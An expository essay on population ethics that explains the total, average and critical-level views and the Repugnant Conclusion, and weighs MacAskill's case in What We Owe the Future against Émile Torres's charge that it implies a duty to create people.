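# Torres's objection to the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion in MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

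## What the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion say

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It reached an unusually wide audience in August 2022, when William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Prospect magazine described MacAskill that year as a 35-year-old philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The book defends longtermism, which *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review by Plant (2023), describes as the idea that making the far future go better is a key moral priority today. A stronger form makes it *the* key priority. One of the book's critics was Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian. In *Don’t Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch*, the podcast Tech Won't Save Us introduced Torres as a doctoral candidate at Leibniz University Hannover whose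 history of human extinction was about to be published.

MacAskill leans toward the view that adding happy lives makes the world better, and is inclined to accept that view's best-known awkward consequence, the Repugnant Conclusion. Torres (2022) says in the Salon article *Understanding "longtermism"* that longtermist thinking makes creating future people, above all digital people living in vast computer simulations, "one of our most important moral obligations".

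### Wellbeing levels and three ways of ranking populations

To compare populations, philosophers assign each life a number, its wellbeing level, which measures how good the whole life is for the person living it, not how they feel on a given day. Philosophers don't think exact scores are available in practice, but use them to make arguments easier to check. *Population Ethics*, a textbook chapter by Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), calls the scores a simplification for illustration. In *Reasons and Persons*, the book that set the terms of the modern debate, Parfit (1984) allowed only rough or partial comparisons between lives.

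A life at zero on this scale is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. It might contain nothing good or bad, or its good and bad might balance exactly. A life above zero is worth living for the person who has it, while a life below zero is worse than nothing for that person.

Suppose an outcome contains n people, with wellbeing levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Here n includes everyone who ever lives, not only the people alive at some date. Parfit points out that if an average included only the people left alive after we act, killing everyone but the most ecstatic would count as an improvement. Three formulas then give three rankings of outcomes.

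Total view: value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average view: value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Critical-level view: value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed positive level

The formulas differ on the effect of adding one person while everyone else's level stays the same. On the total view, the new person adds w, so any life above zero improves the outcome. On the critical-level view, the new person adds w − c, so a life that is worth living but falls below c makes the outcome worse. On the average view, the effect depends on the existing average, so a new person at level 6 raises an average of 5 but lowers an average of 7.

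Take two small populations, P with ten people at level 10 and Q with thirty people at level 4, and set c at 2.

| | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 10 people at level 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Q: 30 people at level 4 | 120 | 4 | 60 |
| Better outcome | Q | P | P |

The critical-level ranking depends on c. The two populations tie at 90 when c is 1, and Q ranks higher at any lower c. When c is 0, the formula is the total view. Plant notes that MacAskill's working position is a critical-level view with a low positive c, which is close enough to the total view that Plant treats the two as one.

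The three formulas can rank P and Q differently only if P and Q have different numbers of people. If both had n people, dividing both totals by n or subtracting n × c from both would not change which was larger.

The table also shows that the total view's ranking depends on where zero lies. Suppose we set zero too low, and lives at level 3 are really the neutral ones. Every score then drops by 3. P becomes ten people at 7, a total of 70, and Q becomes thirty people at 1, a total of 30, so the total view now favours P. The average view still favours P by six points. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Greaves (2017) notes that the total view is well-defined only once we have chosen a zero point.

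### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit gave the Repugnant Conclusion its name and its standard wording. According to it, for any population of ten billion or more people, all with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are "barely worth living". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who observed that on utilitarian principles population should grow until total happiness, rather than average happiness, peaks. Parfit was the one who treated the idea as a problem, and *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), whose 29 signatories include MacAskill, still uses his sentence.

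Simple arithmetic shows that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. If population A has 10 billion people, each at wellbeing level 100, its total wellbeing is 1,000 billion. If everyone in population Z is at level 1, Z has a greater total once it has more than 1,000 billion people, and the total view then ranks it above A.

The argument works with other figures too. If the lives in Z are at 0.01, Z needs a little over 100,000 billion people to have the greater total. In general, a population at any positive level e has more total wellbeing than N people at level Q if it has more than N × Q / e people, which is always a finite number. The argument assumes that wellbeing behaves like ordinary numbers, so that any positive amount, however small, exceeds any other if we add it to itself enough times. Some philosophers deny this.

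The average view ranks A far above Z, because average welfare is 100 in A and 1 in Z. The critical-level view with c set at 2 does too. A scores 980 billion, while Z scores minus 1,001 billion because each person in it counts for minus 1. Adding more people at Z's welfare level lowers its score further.

Parfit reaches Z by stages, which makes it easier to see how anyone could be drawn toward it. Population B has twice as many people as A, and their lives are somewhat worse but more than half as good. The sum is therefore greater in B, just as two bottles more than half full hold more than one full bottle. The same step leads from B to C, and so on to Z. If each step doubles the population and cuts everyone's level to 60 per cent of what it was, A's total of 1,000 billion becomes 1,200 billion in B and 1,440 billion in C. After nine steps there are 5,120 billion people at a level of about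 1, with a total of roughly 5,160 billion. On the total view, each step is an improvement. Parfit compares the end of the series to a heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each, which may contain more milk than any other arrangement. Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since Parfit and others have derived it from weaker premises.

The clause "other things being equal" limits the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit (1986) explains in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that a larger population might be worse in some other way, for instance because it involved injustice. The conclusion is only that a big enough gain in the number of worthwhile lives could outweigh the loss in their quality.

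The Repugnant Conclusion is also not a forecast or a population policy. Parfit grants that nobody with finite resources could face a choice between A and Z, because making each life in Z worth living would take too many resources. Chappell and colleagues likewise say that the total view need not imply that we should maximise population in practice. But Parfit thought the view's defenders could not dismiss Z as a fantasy, and his reply seems right. Suppose someone believes that only the relief of suffering matters, which implies that the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be the best outcome. They could not defend their view by adding that we happen to be unable to bring this about. Z is impossible because resources are limited, and we can understand what it would be like if we had enough.

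### What "barely worth living" means

Much of the conclusion's force comes from how readers picture the lives in Z. Parfit described two kinds of life just above zero: one whose ecstasies only just make its agonies worth enduring, and one that is drab throughout. In the 1986 essay, he asks us to imagine the drab kind. The people in Z never suffer, and their lives contain nothing bad but very little good, since all they have is "muzak and potatoes".

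Critics often describe lives grimmer than those in the Repugnant Conclusion. Erik Hoel's essay *We owe the future, but why?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective the month the book came out, describes a world filling up with places worse than the worst slums of Bangladesh. If people there suffer so much that their lives are bad for them on the whole, their levels are below zero, so adding them would lower the total and, on the total view, make the outcome worse. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly attributes much of the repugnance to readers picturing a medieval peasant caked in mud when Parfit has stipulated a life with nothing bad in it.

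Chappell and colleagues stress that a life barely worth living is still worth living, and that the person who has it has reason to be glad of it. They also report an argument that a life of nothing but muzak and potatoes, Parfit's illustration of life in Z, would not be worth living. If so, we can learn little from our dismay at that illustration about lives that are slightly good.

An accurate description of Z does not remove the objection, though. A contributor to the blog Astral Codex Ten says that the repugnance never depended on the lives being especially bad. The contributor objects that people must be sadder and poorer than they might have been so that more of them can fit in. This complaint applies however Z is described, because everyone in Z is, by construction, far worse off than everyone in A.

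### Better, reason, obligation

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about which outcome is *better*. Readers can easily slide from this to a claim about what we have some moral reason to do, and then to one about what we are obliged to do.

Parfit separates these in a case called the Happy Child. A couple are deciding whether to have another child, whose life would be well worth living and whose existence would not on balance be worse for anyone else. The couple's own reasons for and against, such as the pleasure of another child and the harm to their careers, are evenly balanced. Parfit asks whether it would be better if the extra life were lived, and whether the couple have a moral reason to have the child. People who answer yes might add that this reason tips the scale, so that *perhaps* the couple ought to have the child. Even this tentative conclusion depends on the couple's other reasons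 being evenly balanced.

"Better" in this sense applies to outcomes, not to people or acts. Parfit's example is the Lisbon earthquake. It would have been better if the earthquake had not happened, although nobody could have prevented it or had a duty to.

Greaves thinks that if adding a happy person makes the world better, then presumably we have some moral reason to add one when we can. She calls this implication fairly weak, since other moral or personal reasons may easily override that reason. Many people still reject the implication and count it against the total view, because they think the happiness a possible child would enjoy gives nobody any moral reason to create that child.

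To derive an obligation, we need the further premise that we ought always to bring about the best outcome we can. Many philosophers who care about good outcomes deny this. Some believe in constraints, which forbid certain acts even when the results would be better. Some believe in prerogatives, which allow people to give extra weight to their own lives and projects. A couple with such a prerogative could agree that having another child would make the world better, and that this is a reason to have one, but still decline without doing anything wrong.

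The total view only ranks outcomes. Total utilitarianism adds the premise that we ought to bring about the best one. A comparison from Chappell and colleagues shows why this premise matters. We can raise an existing person's wellbeing from level 1 to level 100, or we can leave that person at 1 and create someone new at 100. Helping adds 99 to the total and creating adds 100, so on the total view creating the new person gives the better outcome. A total utilitarian must say that, other things equal, we ought to create the new person. Someone who holds only the total view can accept that ranking and still say that we owe our help to the person who already exists.

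People use "total utilitarianism" in different senses, which causes some of the confusion. In *What does the future ask of us?*, a talk on longtermism, Mogensen uses it to mean just the ranking of outcomes by summed welfare. A listener who takes the phrase in its fuller sense will think Mogensen is describing a duty, when Mogensen has only defined a way of comparing outcomes.

Rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of us accept some obligation to make the world better when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice and violates no one's rights. Anyone who accepts such an obligation needs a way to judge which outcomes are better, and must at some point say how A compares with Z.

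MacAskill has denied being a utilitarian. The Intrinsic Perspective reports this denial but objects that most of the book's arguments for longtermism appeal to utilitarian reasoning anyway. That may be a fair complaint about the arguments, but the denial is consistent with the total view, because a person can hold that Z is better than A and also that nobody is ever obliged to have a child to increase total wellbeing.

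## How MacAskill arrives at the total view

MacAskill argues for the total view in chapter 8, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?" He answers yes, other things being equal, but immediately adds that nobody deserves blame for not creating happy people, as Wolfendale points out in *The Weight of Forever*. The answer matters to longtermists because it "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (p. 168, quoted by Schliesser (2023) in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). If happy lives add no value just by existing, then the absence of future people after an extinction is not a loss in itself.

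### Neutrality and the Asymmetry

In most of the chapter, MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a person whose life would be agony. Together, these two attitudes form the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not in itself good.

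On page 172 MacAskill challenges anyone who holds both attitudes. He thinks that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would be just as good an argument that creating a flourishing one is good. Presumably the idea is that the miserable life is bad to create because of how it would feel to the person living it, and a flourishing life also feels some way to the person living it. He then describes some happy children, imagines their happiness continuing through rewarding lives, and asks whether the world is at least a little better because they exist, leaving aside their effects on others. He finds it intuitive that it is.

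Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, replies that many arguments support the claim that creating an unhappy person is bad without supporting the claim that creating a happy person is good. One is that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, while the absence of pleasure is a problem only if somebody is going without it. Another relies on theories that define happiness as freedom from cravings, frustrations and other disturbances. On those theories, a perfectly contented life has a wellbeing of zero and no life can have more, so creating someone can be bad but can never be good for its own sake.

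That is enough to refute the claim about "any" argument, but it may not persuade many readers. Someone who thinks that joy makes a life better than mere calm will reject the theory of happiness. MacAskill can also say that the proper counterpart to the presence of suffering is the presence of pleasure, not its absence. If the suffering in a new life counts against creating it, we still need a reason why the pleasure doesn't count in favor.

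Vinding's complaint about the children seems stronger. "Existence" could mean that the children go on living or that they came into existence. Children who already exist have interests that an early death would thwart, so a defender of the Asymmetry can agree that the world is better if their good lives continue.

### The survey evidence

MacAskill also appeals to what ordinary people think. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. According to MacAskill (p. 173), participants were just as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. The paper does conclude that people consider the first good and the second bad, and so are not neutral.

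Vinding accepts this as a summary of one question but objects that other parts of the study suggest the opposite. On average, participants thought a population needs at least three happy people for each unhappy one before it is better for that population to exist than not. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median respondent wanted 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each unhappy one, before pressing it.

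One of the study's authors, commenting under Vinding's post, described another pilot with 101 participants. Some rated the creation of a happy person and others the creation of an unhappy person, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). The happy person averaged 4.4, just above the midpoint of 4, and the unhappy person 1.4. The author attributed this apparently strong support for the Asymmetry mostly to the wording, which involved a magical machine and a button. Ratings for *preventing* these creations were far less lopsided, averaging 3.1 for the happy person and 5.5 for the unhappy one. Another change of wording that should have made no difference moved the median ratio of happy to unhappy people from between 3 and 4 to 8.5. The author warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single study of this kind.

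The intensity of the feelings ought to matter a great deal, but participants gave it less weight. When they weighed the best bliss imaginable against the worst suffering imaginable, they wanted 72 per cent of people to be in bliss, or about 2.6 for each sufferer. When the suffering was extremely mild, they still wanted 62 per cent.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later asked two experts to assess the paper, and Reinstein summarised their reports. One of them, Stijn Bruers, pointed out that the researchers asked what share of happy people would make a world positive overall, but not what share of unhappy people would make it negative. Someone might weigh happiness and suffering equally and still answer "three to one" because they want a clear majority before calling a world either positive or negative. Bruers has only weak confidence in the finding that people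 reject neutrality and the Asymmetry. Participants also rated adding a person of exactly neutral happiness as a slight improvement, at 4.23 out of 7. On the total view, adding that person makes the world neither better nor worse, so participants were probably counting something besides wellbeing.

Caviola and colleagues describe an older survey by the economist Spears that fits MacAskill's reading better. Participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought that the child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to the decision, and only 15 per cent thought that the suffering alone was. Strict neutrality therefore seems to be a minority view among the people surveyed, but we can infer little from their answers about how much happiness they think it takes to outweigh suffering.

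### Bob, Angela and the child with migraines

MacAskill's next argument depends on how easily any of us might never have existed. A small change in the timing of conception produces a different child, so almost any policy with lasting effects changes who lives later. Plant gives the example of a policy that leads to Bob existing instead of Angela. Even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, the policy has not made anyone's life better than it would otherwise have been. MacAskill infers that if we are neutral about who comes into existence, we must regard all long-term interventions as equally worthwhile, and a plan to limit climate change as no better than doing nothing.

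Wolfendale answers that we can have obligations to whoever follows us, without having any particular individuals in mind. A school can owe its future pupils a safe building before anyone has enrolled. This seems a good answer about obligations, but it doesn't explain why the outcome with Bob is better than the outcome with Angela.

On pages 176–177 MacAskill turns to a single couple. The woman has a vitamin deficiency, and a child they conceive now will suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements and they wait, they will have a different child without migraines. Either child would have a life worth living. We can label the outcomes N (no child), M (the child with migraines) and H (the healthy child). The argument runs:

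1. If adding a happy person is neutral, M is exactly as good as N.
2. For the same reason, H is exactly as good as N.
3. So M and H are exactly as good as each other.
4. But H is clearly better than M, so adding a happy person is not neutral.

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya calls MacAskill's claims about population ethics contentious and counterintuitive. As Wolfendale reports, Setiya replies to this case that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "exactly as good". Being a philosopher may be neither better nor worse than being a poet, yet an employed philosopher is better off than an unemployed one. Philosophers call two options on a par when neither is better but they are not exactly as good as each other. If N is on a par with both M and H, nothing follows about how M compares with H, and we can say without contradiction that the healthy child is the better outcome.

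Wolfendale would rather talk about duties than outcomes. In *practical reasoning*, a thread written while reading the book, Wolfendale (2022) complains that MacAskill never considers a conditional obligation: you may have a child or not, but if you do, you should conceive it in the way that avoids the migraines. The philosopher Johann Frick has developed this approach in detail. It gives the couple sensible advice, but MacAskill was asking which outcome is better, and accepting the conditional obligation doesn't answer that question.

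One could also keep exact equality and drop the first step, holding that creating the healthy child and creating no one are equally good, and that creating the child with migraines is worse than either. Vinding replies to MacAskill that the case supports only the claim that creating the healthy child is better than creating the other, which a defender of the Asymmetry can accept while denying that creating either child is better than creating none. This is consistent, but it implies that creating the child with migraines makes the world worse, even though that child's life is well worth living. If a life better than the healthy child's were possible, the same reasoning would put the healthy child's life below zero, and so on until only the best possible life was neutral. Vinding can accept this, having argued that no life is positive in itself, but most people who feel neutral about happy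 lives would not want to. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues more generally that it is hard to spell out neutrality without producing reasons to prefer an empty future.

One could try to avoid this consequence by letting the ranking depend on the available options, so that M is as good as N when they are the only two and worse when H is also possible. But then whether one outcome is better than another depends on a third outcome that may never happen.

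Parity therefore looks like the best reply, but it has its own difficulty. Steele (2022) explains it in *Neutrality about creating good lives* with an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose there are two people, at wellbeing levels 3 and 4. On neutrality, adding a third person at level 1 makes the outcome no worse. Having all three people at level 3 is plausibly better than that, because the total is higher (9 instead of 8) and wellbeing is more equal. If it is better, it cannot be worse than the original outcome, even though one of the original people has dropped from 4 to 3 and the only other change is the addition of someone whose existence was supposed to be neutral.

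The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality "greedy" for this reason. Since climate change will alter the size of the population, Broome concluded that a believer in neutrality would have to call global warming neutral too, because the harm combined with a neutral change in numbers would count as neutral overall. Steele thinks some versions of neutrality are less greedy than the one Broome had in mind, but does not think any of them escapes the problem.

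### Choosing among the rival views

Having set aside neutrality, MacAskill needs another way to value new lives. According to Wolfendale, he begins by conceding that every consistent view in population ethics has consequences that are hard to accept, so we have to choose which ones to tolerate.

The average view fares worst. *Book Review*, the Astral Codex Ten piece on *What We Owe the Future*, gives an example in which five billion people live in constant agony at level −100 and we add five billion more at −90. The average rises to −95, so on the average view this is an improvement.

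The critical-level view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 2. Adding one hundred people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, counts as −100. Adding one person at level −50 counts as −52. So on this view, it would be better to create the one person in misery than the hundred with modestly good lives.

That leaves the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion, which MacAskill says he is inclined to accept. He calls the conclusion unintuitive, but points to a public statement in which he and 28 other philosophers said it should not be a decisive reason to reject a theory that implies it. He also thinks the conclusion follows from premises that are hard to give up.

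Plant objects that the defence of the total view takes only about four pages, and that mentioning the statement could leave readers thinking that philosophers grudgingly agree on the total view, when many still regard it as a non-starter. The signatories agreed only that one objection is not decisive. The *Book Review* would rather say that creating happy people is not praiseworthy, and put up with the awkwardness, than accept the argument's conclusion.

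Vinding thinks MacAskill discusses the wrong objection. Nobody has to suffer in the Repugnant Conclusion, but according to the *Very* Repugnant Conclusion, enough lives barely worth living could make up for any number of hellish ones. Vinding notes that MacAskill himself has called this the strongest objection to his favoured view, but it does not appear in the chapter.

### The "low but positive" critical level

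MacAskill does not end the chapter as a straightforward totalist, because he is not certain that the total view is true. He thinks we should weigh the theories we find plausible by how likely we think each is to be correct. A simple case shows how this changes the result. Suppose someone gives the total view a probability of p and a critical-level view a probability of 1 − p. The expected value of adding a life at level w is then:

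p × w + (1 − p) × (w − c) = w − (1 − p) × c

This is the critical-level formula again, with a lower critical level of (1 − p) × c. If p is 80 per cent and c is 10, the new critical level is 2. The sum only makes sense if a unit of value means the same in both theories. Adding a theory such as the average view makes less difference as populations grow, because one more life barely changes the average of a huge population but still adds as much to the total. MacAskill credits Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves with extending the method to a range of theories, including some that try to capture neutrality. He says on page 187 that the result is a "low but positive" critical level.

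MacAskill leans toward the total view as a theory but recommends acting on a slightly different view. With a critical level of 2, population A from the earlier example is still better than Z, but worse than a little over 980 billion people at level 3. If lives at level 3 also seem barely worth living, he has kept the Repugnant Conclusion almost entirely. He has also accepted a little of the Sadistic Conclusion.

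Vinding objects that the calculation seems to leave out asymmetric theories, and that giving these theories real weight might mean that creating new people generally doesn't benefit them. MacAskill replied that he had cut a longer discussion from an earlier draft. He accepts that under reasonable uncertainty we should give suffering more weight than happiness, and says chapter 9 makes the similar point that the worst possible world is more bad than the best possible world is good. Giving suffering more weight is a second departure from the plain total view, which weights a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally.

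MacAskill rejects the view that some suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. He argues that anyone who holds it seems forced to prefer removing a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of one life of suffering to guaranteeing a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding answered that this example mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. The example does little to settle the case where the suffering is certain. In that case, if the choice is between preventing a lifetime of extreme torture and creating any number of blissful lives, Vinding thinks that preventing the torture is the reasonable choice.

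### What this adds to the case against extinction

The *Book Review* retells a comparison MacAskill takes from Parfit, between a nuclear war that would kill nine of the world's ten billion people and a slightly bigger one that would kill all ten billion. The bigger war would kill one billion more people. On the total view, we also have to count everyone who would have lived afterwards, and that number could be enormous. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that even on a low estimate there will be about 1,000 future people for each person alive today.

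Setiya points out that if extinction would prevent eight trillion lives, then reducing its probability by one in a million is worth eight million lives on average, and a strict utilitarian should choose it over saving a million people now. A low critical level changes little. If future lives averaged level 50, a critical level of 2 would reduce their value by only 4 per cent, but one of 40 would reduce it by 80 per cent, and one of 60 would make a longer future worse than a shorter one.

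All of this assumes that future lives will be good on the whole. MacAskill argues in chapter 9 that there is some reason to expect this, but Vinding replies that MacAskill never shows that the good lives could make up for the extremely bad ones a vast future would also contain.

People who accept neutrality still have reasons to prevent extinction. MacAskill grants that they can care about the deaths of everyone now alive and about the art and science that would never exist. Schliesser adds that one can want civilisation to survive without relying on a theory about the wellbeing of additional people. But people who accept neutrality cannot count the missing generations as a loss. Setiya thinks this brings us much closer to the common-sense view that the death of 99 per cent of humanity is most of the way to the worst case.

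Steele doubts that neutrality fits common sense so well. If future lives are neutral in the greedy sense, then extinction is not clearly worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, which is the result Setiya wants. But extinction is not clearly worse than world peace either, because peace also leads to many new people being born, and their neutral lives can cancel out all the good that peace does for people already alive.

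## Torres's charge that creating people becomes a duty

Torres thinks that anyone who counts the missing future generations as a loss ends up with a duty to create them.

### What Torres wrote in 2022

Torres made the charge in several Salon articles, the first two of which came out before MacAskill's book. In *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future* (April 2022), Torres wrote that longtermists try to maximise "happy people" the way businesses try to maximise profit.

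Torres gave the argument in full in *How Elon Musk sees the future*, published in Salon in July 2022. Musk had retweeted "Astronomical Waste", a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ biological humans per century, or 10³⁸ people if they lived as digital minds in computer simulations. On the second figure, every second we delay colonising space loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Torres traced this reasoning to total utilitarianism, which counts happy people who do not exist yet. On that view, Torres wrote, "Our ultimate moral task is to bring them into existence." The article mentions neither MacAskill nor the Repugnant Conclusion.

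In August, just after the book came out, Torres turned their criticism to MacAskill and the movement around him. Torres now said longtermists believe that ensuring as many digital people as possible exist is *one* of our most important obligations. They took the figure of 10⁴⁵ possible digital people from a 2021 paper by MacAskill and Greaves. With numbers that large, Torres argued, even a tiny chance of helping to create these people could have far more expected value than helping the poor today.

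Torres acknowledged that the book is milder, because it makes the far future *a* key priority, not *the* key priority, but still objected to MacAskill's claim that we should worry more about underpopulation than overpopulation. That claim is weak evidence that MacAskill believes in a duty to create people for the sake of their happy lives. On Torres's own account, MacAskill's reason is that more people bring more technological progress, and MacAskill suggests that artificial researchers could sustain it instead.

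In *Selling "longtermism"* (September 2022), Torres argued that the book hides the movement's radical side. In 2019 MacAskill had considered two definitions of longtermism. Under the weaker one, a longtermist is particularly concerned that the long run goes well, and under the stronger one, we should be *most* concerned about long-run outcomes. He thought the stronger view was probably right but used the name for the weaker one, because the weaker view appealed to more of the public and he thought it would achieve most of what longtermists wanted.

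Torres (2022) put the charge most briefly in November, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist projects. In *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, they wrote that for longtermists "could exist implies should exist", provided the lives would be better than miserable. They discussed MacAskill at some length but again did not mention the Repugnant Conclusion, which is an objection to how the total view ranks outcomes. Torres was mainly objecting to what longtermists would have us do.

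### How more value becomes a duty

The argument Torres attributes to utilitarians in the July Salon article runs roughly as follows:

1. We ought to maximise the total amount of value in the universe.
2. Value consists of something like pleasurable experiences, and people matter because they contain it.
3. So each additional happy person adds value.
4. So we ought to create as many happy people as we can.

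The conclusion that we have a duty to create people is too strong even for a total utilitarian. Torres acknowledges that we can also raise the total by making existing people happier, and when resources are limited we may have to choose between the two. If a supply of food could support ten people at wellbeing level 10 or twelve at level 8, the totals are 100 and 96, so a total utilitarian should prefer the ten. We would have a duty to create people only when that adds more to the total than anything else we could do with the same resources. With Bostrom's numbers this qualification hardly matters in practice, because no improvement to eight billion lives is likely to add as much as 10³⁸ new ones.

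MacAskill agrees that happy lives add value. In their review of the book, *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Read and Torres (2023) quote his reasoning that good lives are good and "more of a good thing is better". His critical level is slightly above zero, so he would not count every life better than miserable as an improvement, but this is a small difference.

MacAskill rejects the argument's claim that we have a duty to maximise. The sentence that Read and Torres quote is about what makes the world *better*, not what we are obliged to do, and MacAskill denies being a utilitarian. As evidence against him, Torres noted in November that leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, "describe themselves as having more credence in utilitarianism than any other positive moral view". But someone can have more credence in utilitarianism than in any other theory and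 still think it is probably false, for example by giving it a probability of 40 per cent and each of three rivals 20 per cent. If the rivals all deny that we have a duty to create people, this person will probably deny it too.

MacAskill's remark that nobody deserves blame for not creating happy people does not settle whether there is a duty to create them. A utilitarian could say that a couple act wrongly by remaining childless, but that blaming them would do more harm than good. To reject the duty, MacAskill has to deny that the couple do anything wrong. He can do that consistently by granting them a prerogative to live as they choose.

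Torres has a better case if the duty falls on societies. The actions Torres has in mind are mostly things like surviving, colonising space and building the computers on which digital people would live, and a couple's right to decide whether to have children has no obvious bearing on these. MacAskill thinks safeguarding the future should be a key moral priority, partly because the people in it would have good lives. So he seems committed to saying that we have a serious moral reason to act in ways that lead to many more people existing, which many readers would call a duty.

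Longtermism doesn't by itself imply a duty to create as many people as possible. A government that spends money on preventing nuclear war protects everyone now alive, and can treat future generations as a further reason to spend it. The strength of this reason depends on which version of longtermism we accept. If the far future is one key priority among several, it has to share the budget with causes like global poverty. The stronger version makes it *the* key priority, which would usually take precedence, and this is why it matters to Torres that MacAskill once called that version "probably right". But even the stronger version is only the view that we should care most about how the long run goes, and someone could hold it because they wanted to prevent future suffering. It becomes a view about creating people when we combine it with something like the total view, as MacAskill is inclined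 to do.

### People as containers

The duty to create people doesn't depend on the claim that people are containers of value. If we ought to maximise value, and happy lives add value, we have a duty to create people regardless of why happy lives add value. Torres includes the container claim because they think it shows what is wrong with the whole approach.

The word "container" comes from Bostrom. In his "Letter from Utopia", an imaginary posthuman tells us that our "container" could not hold even a splash of its joy, and in "Astronomical Waste" he calls people "value-structures". Torres wrote in Salon that July that utilitarians think we matter only as a means of getting value into the universe, so one person can replace another without loss. Torres thinks we matter as ends in ourselves. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres asks whether we exist to maximise value or value exists to benefit people,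 and endorses the second view.

Torres wrote *A Harmful Idea* in answer to *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) by Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Balwit was replying to two essays that Torres had published before any of the Salon articles. Balwit points out that utilitarians don't believe value exists apart from people, because someone has to have the good experiences. This seems right about where the value comes from, but it doesn't answer the complaint about replacement. If one person at level 50 disappears and another at level 50 takes their place, the total is the same.

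Torres gives several cases to show why this is troubling. In one, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born, also in a thousand years. Torres stipulates that both acts reduce the world's total happiness by the same amount. If only the total matters, their acts are equally bad. Torres says that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey if that were certain to stop him, but that torturing Suzy would be out of the question.

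In another case, a runaway trolley is heading down a track with nobody on it. If it carries on, then for complicated reasons five people who would otherwise have been born will never exist. We can divert it onto a second track, where it will kill one person. Torres thinks the kind of longtermist they are criticising would divert it.

A total utilitarian would have to kill the one person if the five lives together contained more wellbeing than that person stood to lose. But someone who accepts the total view and also believes in constraints can refuse, because killing an innocent person is wrong even when the result would be better. They can also distinguish Joey from Suzy, since only Joey is going to murder anyone.

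This answers the charge about duty but not everything that bothers Torres. The person who refuses to divert the trolley must still say that the world would have been better if the trolley had changed tracks by itself. Torres would presumably reject that too. They compare the death of their best friend with the non-birth of "Jack", who might have been conceived but never was, and say that these losses belong in entirely different universes. On the total view, leaving aside the grief of survivors, Jack's case could even be the worse one, because a friend who dies at 40 has already had half a life, while Jack misses all of his.

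The container objection works better against the ranking than against the duty. Anyone who uses it has to explain why the happiness of a possible person counts for nothing, or for much less, and this raises the difficulties with neutrality again. Torres acknowledges the problems with such views but doesn't try to solve them in the reply to Balwit.

### A hundred happy people and twenty thousand more

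Read and Torres discuss lives barely worth living by imagining a world of 100 people, each with a happiness level of 100, for a total of 10,000. We could double everyone's happiness, bringing the total to 20,000, or leave these people as they are and add 20,000 others at level 1, bringing it to 30,000. Read and Torres say that MacAskill must tell us to choose the second option, and that most of us can see at once that adding these people would not make the world better.

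This case resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, but here the original 100 people stay at level 100, whereas in the Repugnant Conclusion nobody in the larger population has an excellent life. The original people miss out on an improvement, but nobody is worse off than at the start, and the newcomers all have lives worth living. A small-scale version of the Repugnant Conclusion would compare a population of only the original 100 people with one of only the 20,000 newcomers. The newcomers have a total wellbeing of 20,000, twice the original total, so the total view ranks their population higher.

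The example also depends on MacAskill holding the plain total view. His working position is a critical-level view, and a fairly low critical level is enough to reverse the result:

| | Total view | Critical level 0.5 | Critical level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 9,950 | 9,800 |
| Double: 100 people at 200 | 20,000 | 19,950 | 19,800 |
| Add 20,000 people at 1 | 30,000 | 19,950 | −10,200 |

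The two options tie when the critical level is 0.5. Above that, doubling is better, and above 1, adding the newcomers is worse than doing nothing. Read and Torres could repair the example by making the newcomers slightly happier. With a critical level of 2, adding 20,000 people at level 3 scores 29,800, again more than doubling does. Readers who disliked the original example will probably dislike this one nearly as much.

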